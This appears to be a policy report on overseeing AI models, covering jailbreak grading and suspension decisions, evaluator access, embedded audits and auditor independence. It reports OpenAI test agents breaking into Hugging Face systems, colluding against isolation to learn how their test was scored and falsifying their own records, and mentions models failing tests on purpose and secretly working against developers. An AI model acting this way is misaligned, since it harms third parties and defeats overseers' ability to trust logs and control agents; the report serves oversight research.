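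This does not show that any particular grade was wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not count the jailbreaks that developers graded too low, and nobody outside the companies could easily do so, because the grading schemes and submissions are mostly secret.

Developers can fairly reply that they are best placed to grade a flaw's severity quickly. They have the model, the filters' logs and the staff who built the system, and a company that discovers an attack overnight should not have to wait for a committee to grade it. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Outsiders also have biases. A researcher may earn a larger reward or more attention for a more serious jailbreak, and a rival may want a competitor's product withdrawn.

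The best answer to both problems is to let the developer grade a flaw first, then let others challenge the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a marking scheme detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and that people who find flaws be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and the company would include it in published statistics. Readers could then see whether a company routinely graded its own flaws too low. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks for the whole industry.

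A government could require that, if the finder and the developer disagree by more than one level, the developer act on the higher grade for a few days while they wait for the outside grade. This would give the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly. But it would also encourage rivals to exaggerate a flaw's severity, so the rule should apply only to reports with the evidence a second laboratory would need to run the test.

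### From a grade to an action

A developer can respond to a serious jailbreak in three main ways. It can patch the safeguards, usually by training a new classifier; restrict the model to vetted customers or switch off its riskiest functions; or suspend the model entirely. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be before it would suspend a model.

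The right response to a flaw depends on the losses the response would cause as well as the flaw's severity. A simple rule is to suspend a model while the probability of harm that suspension would prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the losses from suspension. Those losses include customers' lost work, defenders' lost protection and the developer's lost sales.

Suppose a customer reports that a jailbroken model can break into hospital networks. The figures here are invented. Officials think there is a 40% chance that the claim is true. If it is, they estimate that each day the model stays in use adds a 2% chance of a major attack, which would do $5 billion in damage. The expected harm is 0.4 × 0.02 × $5 billion, or $40 million a day. Suspending the model costs $20 million a day, so officials should suspend it.

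A second laboratory then tries the technique 59 times, and every attempt fails. This result would have a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true and would be certain if it were false, so officials can lower their estimate of the chance that the claim is true from 40% to (0.4 × 0.05) ÷ (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6), or about 3%. The expected harm falls to about $3.2 million a day, far below the cost of suspension, so officials should restore the model.

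If the laboratory succeeds instead, and the officials accept the claim, the expected harm rises to $100 million a day. But a comparison might then show that other available models give attackers nearly the same help. If that cuts the daily chance of an extra attack from 2% to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $5 million a day, and suspension is no longer justified, even though the jailbreak is real.

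Suspension is not always the best choice even when it passes this test, because a milder measure may do nearly as well. Suppose a patch costs $1 million a day in blocked harmless requests and halves the expected harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers costs $12 million and removes 90% of it. The table adds the cost of each response to the harm that remains, in millions of dollars a day:

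| What officials know | Do nothing | Patch | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has reported the jailbreak | 40 | 21 | **16** | 20 |
| A second laboratory could not reproduce it | 3.2 | **2.6** | 12.3 | 20 |
| A second laboratory reproduced it | 100 | 51 | 22 | **20** |
| It is real, but other models give nearly the same help | 5 | **3.5** | 12.5 | 20 |

The lowest total in each row, in bold, is the best response. Officials who could only suspend or do nothing would start with a suspension when a restriction would have been better.

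The method's weakness is that nobody knows the real probabilities, but officials often need only a rough estimate. In this example, suspension is better than doing nothing whenever the daily chance of an extra attack is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of $5 billion is $20 million. An official who thinks the chance is between 1% and 5% doesn't need a more precise estimate, but one who thinks it is between 0.1% and 1% needs more evidence about that chance.

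The rule also treats a tiny chance of an enormous disaster the same as a small but certain loss when the average loss is equal. Many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, especially if it were irreversible. A government can account for this preference by counting irreversible harm at, say, three times its estimated size, as long as it chooses the multiplier before a dispute begins, as it should with thresholds for new models.

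The severity scale helps with some of these estimates, because capability gain and breadth affect how much harm is possible, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how soon it could happen. A developer may have several days to quietly repair a dangerous jailbreak if a trusted researcher found it and told nobody else, but only hours if the technique is on a public forum.

### Acting first and checking soon after

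Regulators of medical devices and aircraft also have to act before they are sure. US law lets them do so, and in several cases sets a deadline for checking whether they were right.

Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm to health or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The order must offer the company an informal hearing within 10 days of being issued. If the FDA then finds inadequate grounds for the order, it must cancel the order.

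The FDA can extend the order to a recall only after offering that hearing. Even then, it cannot recall devices from hospitals if removing them would endanger health more than leaving them in use. The security leaders who opposed the Fable 5 order made a similar argument about defenders. The law requires the FDA to weigh that risk, but Lutnick's letters don't show that the Commerce Department did so.

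The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, can issue an emergency airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. US agencies must normally invite comments on a new rule and wait at least 30 days after publishing it before it takes effect. In an emergency the FAA can skip both steps, and the directive binds an aircraft's operator as soon as they receive it. Section 46105(c) of title 49 of the US Code requires the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and give it priority, though the law sets no deadline in days for a hearing.

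On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2024-02-51, which applied only to the about 171 aircraft with the same type of panel and grounded each one until it passed an inspection by its operator. The FAA approved a detailed inspection method on 24 January, and airlines began flying the aircraft again within days. The airlines knew what they had to do to return each aircraft to service, whereas Anthropic had no equivalent public condition to meet in June 2026.

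Stricter deadlines apply when the FAA suspends a certificate, such as an airline's permission to operate. The FAA can make the suspension immediate by declaring an emergency. Under section 44709 of title 49, the holder then has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must decide within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep operating during its appeal, which the board must decide within 60 days of filing.

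| Emergency measure | When it takes effect | Deadline for the first check |
|---|---|---|
| FDA order on a medical device | Immediately | Hearing within 10 days of the order |
| FAA airworthiness directive | On receipt | None in days, but the FAA must begin a proceeding immediately |
| FAA suspension of a certificate | Immediately | 48 hours to request a review, then five days for a ruling |

Under the FDA's deadline, Anthropic would have had a hearing by 22 June, eight days before the government lifted the controls. Under the deadlines for FAA certificates, it would have had a ruling by 19 June on whether there was an emergency. The FDA's hearing takes place inside the agency that issued the order, so it offers weaker protection than a ruling by a separate body. But officials would at least have had to defend their evidence while the model was still switched off.

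A government could combine these rules for AI. Officials could suspend a model immediately on a credible report, but would have to give the developer their reasons and evidence within 48 hours. A second laboratory would have until the tenth day to try to reproduce the reported jailbreak and compare the results with those from other models. The suspension would end automatically that day unless officials had renewed it and published their reasons. Officials would therefore have to justify keeping a model suspended, whereas an order under the FDA's law stays in force until the agency cancels it.

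A ten-day suspension could expire while a real danger was still under study. The FDA needed four and a half months to confirm the central claim about St. Jude's transmitters, and an experiment with human specialists would also take longer than ten days. Officials should therefore be able to renew a suspension more than once, if each time they say which tests they have finished, what those tests found and what they still need to learn. Within ten days, a laboratory with access to the right version of a model can run 59 attempts and compare the model with three or four others. Officials who haven't arranged even that by the deadline have a poor case for more time.

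## What access do outside evaluators need?

A second laboratory can check a jailbreak within ten days only if the developer gives it the right version of the model. Checking other claims requires much more access. Evaluators can't confirm, just by typing questions into the product, a developer's claim that its model could not help an attacker even with the filters off, or that its managers followed the company's release rules.

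*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending a model requests and reading its answers. With white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and look for the causes of its behaviour.

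Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for any audit. A model's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves, and sharing them is less risky for the developer than sharing the model's weights. The two positions are compatible because the minimum may not be enough, and how much more access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. Since no number of failed attempts to make a model do something can prove that it never will, verifying developers' most reassuring claims usually requires the deepest access.

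### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with the same access as any customer can show that a safeguard fails. The US government's testers at CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attack that combined them with a way of misleading the agent worked about half the time. But an evaluator with only customer access can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, so they can't say what would happen if the filter broke.

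Testing with the safeguards off shows what a model can do without them. To find this out, UK AISI has tested OpenAI's models with the cyber classifiers disabled, and with internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. These tests can be dangerous. OpenAI lists one such test among several incidents in outside evaluations that it had to contain. The tests also can't show how well the safeguards protect the public.

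Reasoning traces and logs help explain why a model did something. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers usually show customers only a summary or nothing. An evaluator can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it failed a test by mistake or on purpose, but the full reasoning may show which. Logs also record what models do inside the developer, where no customer sees them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. Raw reasoning is good but incomplete evidence, because a model may leave out something that influenced it.

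Weights and training checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) help evaluators trace where a behaviour came from. An evaluator can compare checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared. If a little retraining makes a model good at a dangerous task that it used to refuse or fail, the model probably already had the ability. However, one model's weights don't show whether the company has another model that it hasn't mentioned.

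Outside evaluators need internal documents and access to staff to check whether a company follows its own rules. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR explains that the company gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Readers can't see such evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

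### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that its researchers led, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
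|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; test results chosen to look good | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
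| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain and says the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. AAL-4 would need tamper-evident records across a company's computers and unannounced inspections, much like arms treaty verification.

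The scale is useful because it links the depth of an audit to the conclusions an auditor can honestly report. After three weeks with ordinary access, an auditor can report that it found no evidence of a certain ability. It needs AAL-2 to report that the company followed its release procedure. Anthropic's delay to its next flagship model would be harder still to verify, because an outsider would have to know that the company had not started the training run elsewhere. That requires AAL-3, which no auditor can yet provide.

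One number can also hide a mismatch. An audit may go very deep for a very short time, as METR's best-known investigation did.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

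Hugging Face could see from its own systems that someone had broken in, but not why. The investigators had the agents' raw reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the agents' test was scored, which testing from outside could not have established.

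More access also helped the investigators correct their mistakes. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that stayed out of the attack were likely to be missing. The investigators pointed out such gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, covering the vast majority of agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project's name was the name of an agent.

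The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, affecting about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they saw was small, but they could not rule out larger falsifications that were better hidden. Evaluators who rely on logs therefore need some assurance that the model being investigated could not have edited them.

The investigators reported several limits on their work. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before and how well OpenAI had responded.

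OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

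METR published its own list of requirements a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but could not run the main model or search the training data. Its report is strong evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but it can't show whether OpenAI's next model will do the same.

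### How much time testers get before a release

Access to a model is of little use to outside evaluators without enough time to test it. CAISI and UK AISI test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Early access is often short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. METR had two weeks with one of OpenAI's coding models that autumn.

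SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra but got four, NPR reports. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had.

A short test can find real flaws, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exist. A developer that reports "outside testers found no serious problem" should therefore say how many days the testers had.

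### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and similar ones at Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the companies. Anthropic said that its "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and speak to staff. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

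Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is the more detailed one. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

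METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier would get less information but could still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier would do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
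| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring records, for agreed models and periods |
| METR | Harmful or unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding success) | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run |
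| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training are good enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

METR chooses what to look for within the one training run it is assessing. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks and hopes to return in early 2027 to study how test results affect release decisions.

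The evaluators also have different terms of publication. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which adds that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

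None of this gives evaluators the access an employee has. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Several former OpenAI safety researchers, whom the company had recently dismissed, called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

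The restrictions matter most for claims that something never happened. Apollo will assess one such claim, that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A single attempt would disprove the claim, but if Apollo finds none, it can vouch only for the records it saw. An evaluator who reads the company's Slack messages might learn of a worrying episode in a period that nobody had thought to include.

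The agreements give outsiders far more access than a week with a finished product. No law required OpenAI to sign them, though it had promised independent assessments in a voluntary White House accord. The agreements should produce good evidence on the narrow questions they cover. But thezvi notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An official deciding whether to trust the company's account of its safeguards would want that check.

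### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have three main objections to deep access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without safeguards. An evaluator, especially one that works for several companies, could carry valuable methods to a rival. And logs contain customers' conversations, which may include medical or business secrets.

The fear of theft is reasonable, because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator can test a model's weights without taking them away, by running its retraining instructions or measurements on the developer's computers and collecting the results.

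In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents under strict on-site rules. Staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In three weeks they found several new weaknesses, which suggests that security rules need not stop evaluators from finding serious problems. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, and they have not checked its statement that it fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

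Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement to protect trade secrets. They put confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system, and admit only a "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same for AI audits. It adds that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because the developer could then train its next model to pass them.

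Limited queries can protect customers' privacy. An evaluator writes a question, such as how often the model helped someone look for software flaws, and a program on the developer's computers counts the matching conversations and returns only the total. The evaluator would still need to read a small sample of conversations, with names removed, to check that the program counts correctly. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system called PySyft, in which special hardware hides each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small models that no customer uses.

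These measures all take time and money, and a developer could use security as an excuse to refuse access. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a remedy from financial auditing and proposes that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason. An independent mediator would settle disputes over whether a reason was good.

### The New York DNA program

Courts have dealt with the trade-secret objection before. In the 2010s, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner analysed mixtures of several people's DNA with a program it had written, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). FST calculated how much more probable the evidence would be if the mixture contained the suspect's DNA than if it contained an unknown person's instead. Prosecutors used these figures at trial, but the office refused to show defence lawyers the source code, which it called proprietary.

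In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered the office to give the code to Kevin Johnson's defence team. A protective order barred the defence from making it public. Nathaniel Adams, a software engineer who examined the code for the defence, found a function that the office had not disclosed. Under certain conditions it dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation, and the analyst might not know. Adams concluded that there was serious doubt about whether FST behaved correctly.

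Black-box testing could have missed what Adams found, because an analyst could have run FST on hundreds of samples and seen only plausible final figures. The finding does not show that any particular defendant was innocent, and the medical examiner's office stood by the program.

The protective order addressed the city's objection and let an expert examine the code, but it also kept the expert's finding from other defendants. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. By then the office had used FST in about 1,350 cases and had replaced it with another program. A court or agency that gives an expert confidential access to an AI company's records could avoid this delay by deciding at the start which conclusions the expert may publish.

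Ordinary code runs the filters around a language model, decides which requests go to a weaker model and scores the tests that a release depends on. A hidden rule in any of this code could change a result, as one did in FST. An expert could find the rule by reading the code line by line, as Adams did with FST, but can't read the model's weights that way.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers will never work at OpenAI or Anthropic. They test released models as customers, and the terms of service often forbid the requests that would reveal a flaw. If they make those requests anyway, the company can close their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

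In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for two promises, explained in a post on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research. In the United States this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend people's accounts for such research.

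Researchers would qualify for this protection only if they obeyed the law, respected users' privacy and followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. OpenAI expanded its legal protection to cover some safety research after seeing an early draft. Other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which could discourage researchers whose findings might embarrass them.

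A criminal trying to jailbreak a model looks much like a researcher doing the same. The legal promise still works fairly well, because a court can judge the person's conduct afterwards. Deciding when to suspend an account is harder, because a company that waits for proof may let an attack continue. Under the proposal, researchers could register in advance or appeal to an impartial reviewer after a suspension. A company could suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it within days if the reviewer found that the research was genuine.

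A safe harbour would protect people who look for flaws in released models uninvited, and it would burden developers far less than an embedded team. But it wouldn't give outsiders logs, weights or staff interviews, so it can't support claims about what happens inside a company.

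## What makes an evaluator independent?

Access lets an evaluator find a problem, but the evaluator must also be willing to report it. Outsiders can't measure willingness directly. They can check six terms of the evaluator's work, which largely determine what an unwelcome finding would cost it:

| What to check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | A developer can choose one that has gone easy on others |
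| Who pays, and how | An evaluator that needs the developer's money may avoid offending it |
| Who sets the scope | The developer can steer the work away from its weak points |
| Who can edit or block the report | The public may see only the favourable parts |
| Who can end the contract | The evaluator may soften a finding to keep its place |
| Where staff worked before, and where they may work next | They may own shares in the developer or hope for a job there |

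An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on others. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI chose METR and limited what it could investigate and publish. Readers would learn more from a short disclosure of all six terms than from the word "independent".

A developer can pay an evaluator in ways other than a fee. Developers give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Accenture has a larger potential conflict. Anthropic pays it to evaluate safeguards, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. A harsh report could put that work at risk as well as the evaluation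 fee. There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, but neither company's press release on the evaluation mentioned the promotional work.

Evaluators also recruit from the companies they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees of AI companies often have to wait before they can sell their shares. Until they sell, they gain if their old employer does well. An evaluator can keep these recruits off work involving their old employer, and require all staff to wait before taking a job at a company they have evaluated. But long waiting periods would put off recruits in a field that already has too few.

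Even good written terms may not protect an evaluator that wants to be invited back, because a developer can decline to offer another contract without cancelling the current one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known failure of an audit paid for by the client is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client.

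Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. A similar rule for AI would stop a firm from evaluating a developer whose products it also promotes. But the Act still left companies to hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

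### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

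The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
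3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both arrangements.

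Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of particle readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

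Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported more violations at plants researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new scheme.

The researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty comparison plants also account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

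The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution most at the worst polluters, though not necessarily to legal levels, probably because their owners had a penalty to fear. When the regulator found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

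The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every plant under the new arrangement got that change at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator had certified them. This matters because Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license "independent verification organizations" to test AI companies, and several US states have taken up the idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. He may be right, but if developers can choose among the licensed evaluators, much of the pressure to please clients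 will remain.

Spot checks should also work well for AI evaluations. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a frozen copy of the model, without anyone knowing in advance which fifth. But the laboratory would have to allow for honest disagreement. In Gujarat the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, whereas two careful AI evaluators can get different scores because they gave the model different tools or counted cheating differently.

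Random assignment is harder to copy. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were available for a few hundred plants. If only three groups can test whether a model would secretly work against its developer, random assignment gives the developer a one in three chance of getting the group it would have picked. Assignment would still help, because the developer could not dismiss that group afterwards.

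Evaluators in a small field may also judge each other leniently. If a laboratory repeats METR's tests this month, METR might repeat that laboratory's tests next month. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects in Gujarat might fade if the people doing the spot checks began to collude with the auditors. AI evaluators would find collusion easier because there are fewer of them.

Short assignments would also waste time, because an evaluator replaced every year would leave its successor to start again. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to correct some of their mistakes. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs. An AI evaluator could serve a single three-year term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew.

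One advantage of a small field is that an evaluator with a few famous clients has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can encourage good work, but say recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its audits of Enron still failed.

The Gujarat experiment also relied on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. No US agency has comparable authority over the release of AI models in general. More honest evaluations would still inform customers, investors and courts, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that they alone would make developers behave more safely.

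### The evaluation sector in late 2026

Most of the organisations that evaluate frontier models are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Transluce. A few are businesses. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Accenture is far larger, but its evaluators come from Faculty, its specialist AI business.

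METR's funding has grown very quickly. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a commitment may cover several years.

METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. This funding policy protects METR from losing a fee if it criticises a developer, but not from losing access.

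The sector does not have enough staff for everything that developers have promised. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. According to its *Updates*, between late June and early November 2026 it published evaluations of two models, the Hugging Face investigation, reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring. It has since added work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

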